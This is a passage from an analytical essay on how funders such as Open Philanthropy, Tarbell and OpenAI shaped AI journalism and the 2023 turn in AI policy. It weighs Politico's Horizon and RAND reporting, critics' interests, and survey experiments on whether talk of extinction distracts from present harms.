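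Donors also affect how many reporters cover a subject. The Tarbell fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. The Examiner notes that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. An outside salary can preserve AI coverage while other beats shrink, even if donors never interfere with an article.

Ordinary rules for non-profit news allow this. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which a newsroom keeps full authority over its content but may consider donations for covering particular topics. The American Journalism Project passes on money from OpenAI, and its *Gift Acceptance Policy* likewise requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms the group supports. Anyone who considers such promises worthless in Tarbell's case should probably consider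 them worthless for OpenAI's grants too.

Public television has sometimes used a stricter test. Columbia Journalism Review quotes PBS guidelines that warn against even the perception that funders have influenced a programme, "whether or not their conclusions are justified". The New York broadcaster WNET once returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it paid for had begun. Such cases are rare, and if the rule applied everywhere, a company under investigation could stop the reporting just by making enough people suspicious of it. Disclosure seems a better remedy, provided readers learn who the original donor was.

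Transformer, whose reviewer helped to check Hagey's and Hao's books against each other, is itself a Tarbell project. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and states its editors' view that transformative AI may be near and could pose risks to society as a whole. This background gives little reason to doubt the reviewer's finding that Hao confirms most of Hagey's facts, because anyone can compare the books. There is more reason to doubt the complaint that Hao dismisses catastrophic risk too easily, since it matches both the publication's stated views and its funder's.

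Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders or interviews their staff. That rule might not cover an article about another organisation that Coefficient funds, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. A reader could therefore see a history of 2023 by one grantee and a favourable article about that history by another, without being told that both have the same funder. The policy page lists its last update as 8 September 2025 but uses a name that the funder adopted only in November, so someone has edited it since.

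### More money for AI reporting in 2026

Tarbell's grants grew quickly after the NBC dispute. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would spend the $10 million on newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, a summary of Tani's article that an AI system drafted and editors revised, most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, while earlier ones ran from $1,000 to $20,000. The first two grants went to projects at NPR, the American public radio network, with $480,000 for a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence.

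One of the fund's priorities is reporting on how AI companies and allied political groups influence American politics and regulation. Some of the evidence for future histories of AI policy will therefore come from journalists whose funder has received money from a participant in the policy debate. The priorities Abu-Fadel describes do not include the influence of philanthropies. Tarbell may well pay for reporting on philanthropies anyway, and a critical investigation of Coefficient Giving would be strong evidence that the firewall works.

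Tarbell says it now has two firewalls, one between donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through his newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered. Roose could have heard about any interference, but he was also about to share in a large grant.

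OpenAI pays for journalism too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026), who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He estimates that it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, close to the total Tarbell has received since 2022. He discloses that two of the groups that distribute the money are occasional clients of his. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI doubled its support for one of them, the Lenfest Institute, in September 2026, with $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its own products.

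Most of this money supports local news and the use of AI in newsrooms rather than investigations of AI companies, but recipients still have a reason not to annoy the donor. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for four local newsrooms run by Axios, the first it had funded directly (Nieman Lab, *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms*, 2025). When OpenAI renewed its support for local news in July 2026, Axios disclosed its own agreement with the company in its report, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

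Tofel advises newsrooms that build AI tools with such money to name the company it came from, not just the intermediary. The same rule would have helped NBC's readers, who could have learned that Tarbell paid the reporter but not that the Future of Life Institute paid Tarbell. Tofel worries less about individual philanthropists who have grown rich from AI, because he expects there to be many of them, with different motives. That reasoning doesn't yet apply to Tarbell, which gets nearly 90% of its money from one source.

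Other funders lean the opposite way. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism charity, gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate the effects of AI. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives". The center's fellows may be as independent as Tarbell's, but a historian should expect the two groups to look for different stories about 2023. When both groups report the same fact, their agreement is stronger evidence for it, as it was with Hagey and Hao.

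A further dispute, in November 2026, involved the New York Times. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026) relays claims about Jasmine Sun, a new opinion writer on AI, from ZeroHedge, an often unreliable American website. Earlier in the year Sun had received $50,000 through a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owned Anthropic shares. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its stock market flotation, the Times published her article about what the company's employees believe, without mentioning the payment. Omidyar's shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened.

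Omidyar said that its resident journalists have full editorial autonomy. Sun had also received a Tarbell grant, but Crosson said it was for an August article on data centres, which disclosed the grant. 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that an investor had influenced her work, and ZeroHedge's article included no reply from the Times. If the dates and sums are right, the financial interest was more direct than in the NBC case, because Omidyar stood to gain if Anthropic's share price rose. The article may be fair, but the Times could have disclosed the payment in one sentence.

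## Critics of the 2023 turn and what they stand to gain

Critics of the new attention to catastrophic risk, or of the money behind it, have interests of their own. Scholars who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and invasions of privacy, compete with researchers on catastrophic risk for grants and for officials' time. Investors in AI may expect to earn more if governments leave the industry alone. These interests help explain each group's claims but don't show that the claims are wrong.

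### Politico's article on the Horizon fellowships

The best-known critical account is Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Politico published it on 13 October, 17 days before President Biden signed the executive order, so Bordelon could not have shaped it to fit the order.

He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for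 two congressional committees, and at think tanks.

This part of the article is well supported. Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's own website, and the senators' offices that replied did not dispute the placements he listed for them. Open Philanthropy recorded the first grant as $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022, which matches his figure of nearly $3 million. The same record names the fellows and their host organisations, and shows that the programme was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship.

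The headline's claim that the network "took over" Washington goes much further. Editors often write headlines, and Bordelon's own wording was more careful. He wrote that the fellows were "already involved in negotiations" over AI rules and that critics feared the fellows would crowd out other concerns. He did not identify a clause that a fellow had drafted or a senator whose position a fellow had changed.

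Most of the offices he asked described fairly small roles for their fellows. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS Act, and Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's did not reply. Senators like to be seen making their own decisions, so their staff had a reason to play down outside help. Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would be "drafting legislation", which is better evidence than the offices' accounts and suggests that some fellows did substantial work.

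The clearest case of someone pressing for a particular policy involved RAND, not Horizon. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

The article is also difficult to use as an explanation of the 2023 turn because Bordelon was writing mainly about Congress, which passed no law on frontier models that year. The executive order came from the White House, and he did not report that any Horizon fellow worked there. He covered the order in a later story about RAND. He also wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but he gave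 no examples in the article.

### The wording about applicants' interests

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Bordelon noted that the language was "no longer present" on Horizon's fellowship web page.

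That implies someone deleted an embarrassing sentence, which may be true. But Bordelon was comparing one organisation's document with another's web page, and he did not say whether Horizon's page had ever included the sentence. The 2022 wording is more useful as evidence of what the funder hoped for. It makes the denial look incomplete, because a programme can attract like-minded applicants by advertising its interests, without rejecting anyone for disagreeing.

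Four days later, Fortune (2023) told its newsletter readers that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had not used the word "covertly", though one of his sources called the arrangement "kind of hidden". Fortune also wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", whereas Bordelon had written that they were involved in negotiations. Because Fortune was paraphrasing Bordelon in stronger terms, a historian who cited both articles would be relying on a single investigation.

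### What Politico's sources had at stake

Bordelon quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, more often than any other critic. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint was about discrimination, privacy and people's right to know when an automated system affects them. It was likely to lose influence if Washington turned to catastrophic risk. Bordelon mentioned the Blueprint but did not say that it was a rival programme.

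Venkatasubramanian called the fear of AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction", and asked how likely a catastrophe was and how sure anyone could be. Those were fair questions, although the people he criticised had written about them at length. More usefully, he explained how one subject might displace another. He thought Congress would give technology "one shot" and then stop paying attention, so whoever reached it first would use up the available time. As a former White House adviser, he had some basis for this opinion, and his stake in the Blueprint does not make it less plausible.

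Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the largest companies because few others could meet the requirements. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and would spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on where a law sets its threshold and how quickly smaller firms reach it. Bordelon reported that many experts disputed Levine's claim, but quoted only one of them, Venkatasubramanian. He also reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which fits badly with the theory.

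Two other critics had no obvious stake in which AI risks came first. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the funding arrangement itself. Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" and thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the connection. The public grant record weakens that claim, but he was right that a voter who saw only Horizon's name would not have learned who paid.

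In his best-known remark, Stretton accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress", but Politico's editors supplied the word "industry", which appears in square brackets. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, though it had close ties to two. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its staff sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the board member held no financial interest. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. These replies make personal greed an unlikely motive, but people can also favour a company because they believe in it.

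### Horizon's answers and its accounts

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave a longer defence almost seven weeks later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said fellows had about ten weeks of part-time training, then talked to possible hosts until both sides found a match. Hosts and fellows decided what to work on. He gave examples unrelated to extinction, including audits of AI tools for fairness and a federal programme that sent out free COVID tests. He also said Horizon would refuse money from anyone who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

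A rule like that prevents a donor from dictating a fellow's work, but a donor who is happy with the kind of people Horizon selects has no need to. Zwetsloot's own career shows how small this world was. He had been a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. None of this suggests that he took orders, and critics of the network also accept his main argument, that government lacks technical staff.

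He had declined to tell Bordelon how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, gives a partial answer. It lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Of that, $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors who can stay anonymous, so the couple's share could be anything from 39% to about 86%.

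Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy's launch grants gave Horizon "some runway". Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body, so the $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 would have covered more than four years at that rate. Critics were right that Horizon still depended heavily on its first funder, though it has other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

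Later criticism came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's remark without mentioning that he made it to Politico in 2023. The newspaper counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and objects to Horizon partly because some fellows worked on export controls for chips. Critics in 2023 had feared that the fellows would protect large technology companies, but export controls cost Nvidia, one of the largest, sales in China. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. As in 2023, the fellows' placements are well documented, but there is very little evidence of what they changed.

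### Who paid for the other side

Near the end of his article, Bordelon described experts who wanted Washington to focus on different risks and were "slowly building their own network" as a counterweight. In late September, several civil society groups, including the Algorithmic Justice League and Public Citizen, held a Capitol briefing on AI and civil rights that Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said this loose alliance had far less money than the effective altruists and was much less coordinated.

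Bordelon traced Open Philanthropy's money through think tanks, boards and a marriage, but he did not say who funded the groups at the briefing, which also had wealthy backers. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, mostly on present harms. One was Omidyar Network, some of whose members had received Alstott's confidential email in April.

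Raji was probably right about the imbalance when she spoke. Open Philanthropy had given the Georgetown centre alone $97 million since 2019. But a reader could finish the article thinking that only one side had billionaire funders and paid staff.

### Scholars of present harms

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as two fields competing for scarce public attention and funding. AI safety here mainly means work on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, and AI ethics mainly means work on injustice and harms that people already suffer. They compared 3,550 papers from both fields and found real differences, but also shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that confrontation between the fields can turn into personal attacks and accusations of bad intent.

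AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated decisions affect people, complains in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The group presumably wants funders to spend more on its own subject. The figure is still relevant to a history of 2023, because funding on that scale affects how many experts on each subject an official can find.

Two papers in a 2024 special issue of *First Monday* develop the criticism at length. The first, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), examines how a community worried about catastrophic AI risk sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other, because the same institutions attract newcomers, teach them what to worry about and then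 pay them to study it.

The study is useful evidence for the explanation that credits advocates, because it shows that people and ideas were ready before officials asked for them. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues began it in 2022, while the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was still giving money to the community they were studying. They even discussed why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. So they did not choose the subject knowing that governments would take it up. They later stated that public discussion of existential risk "spurred" policy-makers to turn to this community, but a study of forums and prizes cannot establish that.

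The paper's harshest criticism is that the community is insular. The special issue had a similar weakness. One of its editors, Jenna Burrell, said on the podcast that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they had wanted a "supportive" process. Some earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected that the papers generalised too much about people. Metcalf thought those reviewers were enforcing a norm against criticism. He may be right, but their objection may also have been valid.

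Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports the charge of insularity better than Ahmed's paper because, unlike that paper, it is a statement against interest. Transformer is funded by Coefficient Giving and sympathetic to worries about catastrophic risk, yet the article suggests that AI safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual system outside universities.

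Metcalf also told Hendrix that effective altruist and related non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" this used up. Horizon's budget in its first independent year was about a quarter of that, and covered fellows at agencies and think tanks as well as in Congress. Metcalf gave no source for his figure, and may have included other programmes or a later, larger Horizon budget.

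### The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

The other First Monday paper is by Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve hopes of enhancing or surpassing humanity, or special concern for the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that the wish to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

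On the podcast, Torres applied this to the industry's history. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had belonged to these circles before they founded DeepMind, and Torres thought that without such ideas almost nobody would now be talking about AGI. If so, the companies building AGI and the people warning about it have a common origin. That would help to explain why three laboratory heads signed a statement about extinction, but not why Rishi Sunak listened. The link to eugenics is not evidence for or against the danger being real.

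Both authors have something at stake. DAIR depends on foundations that support work on present harms. Torres spent ten years in the movement, working partly on AI safety, before rejecting it. Torres therefore knows its literature better than most critics, but also has a personal interest in justifying the break.

Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan conceded that the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. For example, Marc Andreessen wants to speed AI up and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both believe that it will largely determine the future. Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan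 sees the underlying dispute as a factual one about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

Much of the rest of Brennan's article is about Torres's opposition to economic growth, which has no bearing on who influenced governments. The complaint about lumping people together deserves more weight because someone on the other side makes it too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of common assumptions about AGI, names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. This matters for a history of 2023 because a donor, a laboratory head and a civil servant may all have read the same books and still have acted for different reasons.

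Critics who focused on present harms also had some influence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) credits their side with informing the European Union's AI Act. That claim comes from a short survey of the field, so it is not strong evidence, but it counts against any history in which talk of extinction silenced everyone else.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

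Many of these critics hold that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Nature's editors took this position in June 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to their editorial, cites a similar piece published in the Washington Post a week later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of the argument in which such talk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which then takes attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that the talk may not have caused the investment, since a simpler possibility is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry more about extinction.

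Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

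Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the third experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how serious it would be. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points for existential harm and 0.12 for immediate harm, and the latter was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. Whichever headlines they had seen, people thought AI was more likely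 to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit. In the third and largest experiment, the estimated difference was slightly positive, so the fall in the second was probably a fluke. Still, the paper's title is a little firmer than its summary, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

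Hoes's leanings make the finding more credible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, reproduces the message in which she announced the paper and contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The blogger, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, found the phrase obnoxious but saw that it suggested a bias against the result Hoes had reported. But her message also celebrated the other half of the result, that people care more about current threats, which someone with her views would have welcomed. The data and code are public in any case.

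### Why this does not settle what happened in Congress

An experiment with headlines in 2024 is weak evidence about lawmakers in 2023. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a Senate committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in their first two experiments to rank the risks, but ranking five worries in a survey is still different from allocating a legislature's time.

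Timing is another problem. By February 2024, the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had already changed how people thought about present harms, it would have affected every group before the experiment began. The experiment could measure only the additional effect of reading five more headlines.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. The authors think the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happened to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. Ahmed was addressing this second question when she said on the podcast that lawmakers who invite people to discuss speculative risks "are actually losing time" on problems with solutions they could already test.

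Some evidence supports each side. Hendrix mentioned that Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums to estimate the probability of doom, so the forum certainly spent some time on it. Three of the four discussions of risk at Bletchley Park concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth concerned effects on society such as unfairness. But Biden's executive order also dealt with present harms, and members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, deepfakes and elections in the second half of 2023. Introducing a bill takes little effort, but Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone there discussed extinction.

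A better test would count hearings, witnesses and staff assignments on each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the changes with those for a technology issue unrelated to AI. Even that would not show what Congress would otherwise have done with the time. Venkatasubramanian's idea that lawmakers had only one shot implies that a law on present harms could have passed and that the new subject displaced it. Supporting this would require finding a specific bill that lost its sponsors or its place on the calendar because of the new subject.

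### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Opponents of regulation use some of the same arguments for the opposite purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had just published an essay describing AI systems as grown more than made and admitting that their developers did not fully understand them.

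Sacks had made his career as a technology investor, and government ethics officials had given him waivers to keep some holdings while he advised on policy. He also worked for a president who wanted few rules for AI. The administration would have had to explain why it was doing so little if Clark's fears were sincere and well founded, but not if they were a sales tactic. None of this makes Sacks's accusation false, but he presented no document or witness that showed Anthropic planning such a strategy.

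Dario Amodei replied a few days later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and denied that the company wanted to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Any supplier would make the first point. The second is stronger because anyone can check it by reading the law, and the exemption makes it hard to argue that this measure was meant to harm small firms. A company known for worrying about safety may still gain in reputation or attract cautious customers.

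Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is an informed opinion, based on his experience of "corporate BS", but readers cannot check it. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere and thought this made the company worse, because it was building what its own staff feared. Shapira's criticism does not depend on Sacks being right about motives.

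Raji and Sacks wanted opposite things from government, but both warned that safety rules would favour the leading laboratories. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Hagey and Hao, because neither Raji nor Sacks claimed to have witnessed anything. Both were predicting the effects of rules, with an argument that had circulated widely since 2023.

By 2026 the Trump administration had moved towards reviewing advanced models. Its officials invited several laboratories, including Anthropic, to go over a proposed framework. They had no wish to do Anthropic a favour, given the government's dispute with it that February. This suggests that a government can worry about powerful models without being fooled by Anthropic, the company Sacks accused. But the officials of 2026 faced much more capable systems and security flaws they could see, so their change of mind is weak evidence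 about why Sunak and Biden acted in 2023.

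## Testing a claim of hidden influence: RAND and the 2023 executive order

Two months after his article on the Horizon fellowships, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that staff at RAND, which had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, had helped to write the executive order. Others have since repeated the claim, often in stronger terms. It is a good test case because it concerns a few specific rules and many of the relevant papers are public.

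The rules are in section 4.2 of the order. LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the main ones. Developers of the most powerful general models had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the rules lasted less than fifteen months.

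"Influence" could mean that RAND was in contact with the drafters, that an interested donor was funding RAND, that RAND supplied text for the order, or that the order would have been different without RAND. Critics often offer evidence for one of the first three as if it proved the last.

### What RAND had proposed in public

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, recommended the core of the reporting rule six months before Biden signed the order. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, he proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for a cluster and 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run. In June, he repeated the reporting proposal to a House committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), this time with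 a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure the order used.

The legal basis also matches. According to LawAI, the government had mostly used the relevant provision, section 705, for one-off surveys of defence-related industries. Using it to require reporting with no end date was unusual, and a drafter would not necessarily have thought of it, so the match suggests that the drafters knew of RAND's idea. A resemblance in general aims would be much weaker evidence. For example, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025) claims that the order mirrored the goals of effective altruists, but almost any official could have written the line it quotes about mitigating AI's risks in order to enjoy its benefits.

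None of this establishes who had the idea first. Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had both worked in the White House before joining RAND in 2022, and may have taken with them an idea already circulating there. An unsigned, undated memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, makes the origin harder to trace. Its references suggest it was written around April 2023. Its writer proposed the same thresholds as Matheny's April testimony and cited section 705, calling this a "novel, though credible" use of the law. One sentence from the memo reappears almost word for word in Alstott's September testimony. The same person may have written both texts, or one writer may have borrowed from the other.

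The order also gave RAND less than it had asked for. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (August 2023) quoted Matheny as saying that a federal regulator could "track and license large concentrations of AI chips". Biden's order created no such licences, and it set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, performs up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so a cluster would have needed roughly 50,000 of them to reach the threshold. Matheny had suggested 1,000 chips in April.

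Matheny made his proposals publicly, but outsiders did not learn until December that RAND had also helped draft the executive order.

### The recording and RAND's replies

Bordelon had obtained audio of an internal RAND meeting. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, three days after the story appeared. At the meeting, employees expressed concern about RAND's work on AI, and some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. Senator Ted Cruz later wrote, citing Bordelon, that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. Cruz also wrote, again citing Bordelon, that Alstott and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4.

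If Matheny said this at the recorded meeting, it is the best evidence in the story. He was speaking to colleagues before the order had become controversial, so he had little reason to hide RAND's part, though the head of an organisation may exaggerate its importance when speaking to staff. His words would establish that RAND was in contact with the White House and helped with drafting, but not what the White House did with RAND's text. The employees' worries are good evidence of a dispute inside RAND but weaker evidence about the order, because most of those employees had probably not worked on it.

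Politico also quoted an unnamed AI researcher, whose words the opinion site Liberty Nation reproduces. The researcher said that by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions", RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation". The quotation doesn't show how the researcher knew this or whether they had wanted a different order. But according to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, so RAND and its critic seem to agree on what happened but not on whether it was proper.

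RAND has described its part differently at different times. In September 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise "in response to requests from policymakers", which would mean that officials approached RAND first. Both versions could be true if officials noticed Matheny's testimony and then asked his staff for help. But "no role" can be right only in a narrow sense, because he had twice recommended the reporting rule to Congress.

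Sella Nevo, who runs a research centre at RAND, gave VentureBeat a more specific defence. He said he and his centre had not known about the order, and that leading companies had promised to protect their models' weights months before RAND published his report on the subject. That is a good answer to the suggestion that his report inspired the rule on weights. But it does not address whether Matheny influenced the rule, since he had asked for measures against model theft in April, before the companies made their promises in July. Nevo also called advising policymakers "literally what we do", which is fair, since RAND runs four research centres for the federal government.

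RAND said that Open Philanthropy, which funded it, did not influence the substance of its recommendations. When Schreckinger put this to Bordelon, he did not claim otherwise. He said the money usually came with a subject to focus on and few other conditions, and that it made critics reluctant to speak publicly. In *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, Matheny described a similar division of labour between a sponsor and RAND: "they own the question. We own the results." He meant federal clients, but a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk also chooses the question.

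### The dates of the grants

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second grant, of $10.5 million, that October. Matheny could spend both grants as he chose, and he put the money into training in technology policy, research for policymakers, RAND's graduate school and a centre for the study of China.

The dates make it unlikely that these grants bought the proposal. Matheny testified in the same month as the first award, before a new training programme or research fund could have produced much. The second award came in the month Biden signed the order. Four later grants added $16 million: $7.5 million across two grants in 2024, $6 million recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, and $2.5 million in May 2025, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging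 Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These four came too late to have paid for the drafting, though a critic could call them a reward.

Matheny's relationship with Open Philanthropy predated the RAND grants, however. Open Philanthropy had supported the Georgetown technology centre he founded, so he did not need a new grant to know what interested the funder.

The 2023 grants came to less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue of over $350 million, but that share understates their importance because most of RAND's clients pay for particular projects. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money as in its famous early years, and credited foundations and some especially ambitious government work.

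The grant records prove that Open Philanthropy funded RAND, but the descriptions of the two 2023 grants do not mention the executive order. Time sheets would be more useful, because they could show whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the hours Alstott and his colleagues spent on the order.

### Senator Cruz's letter

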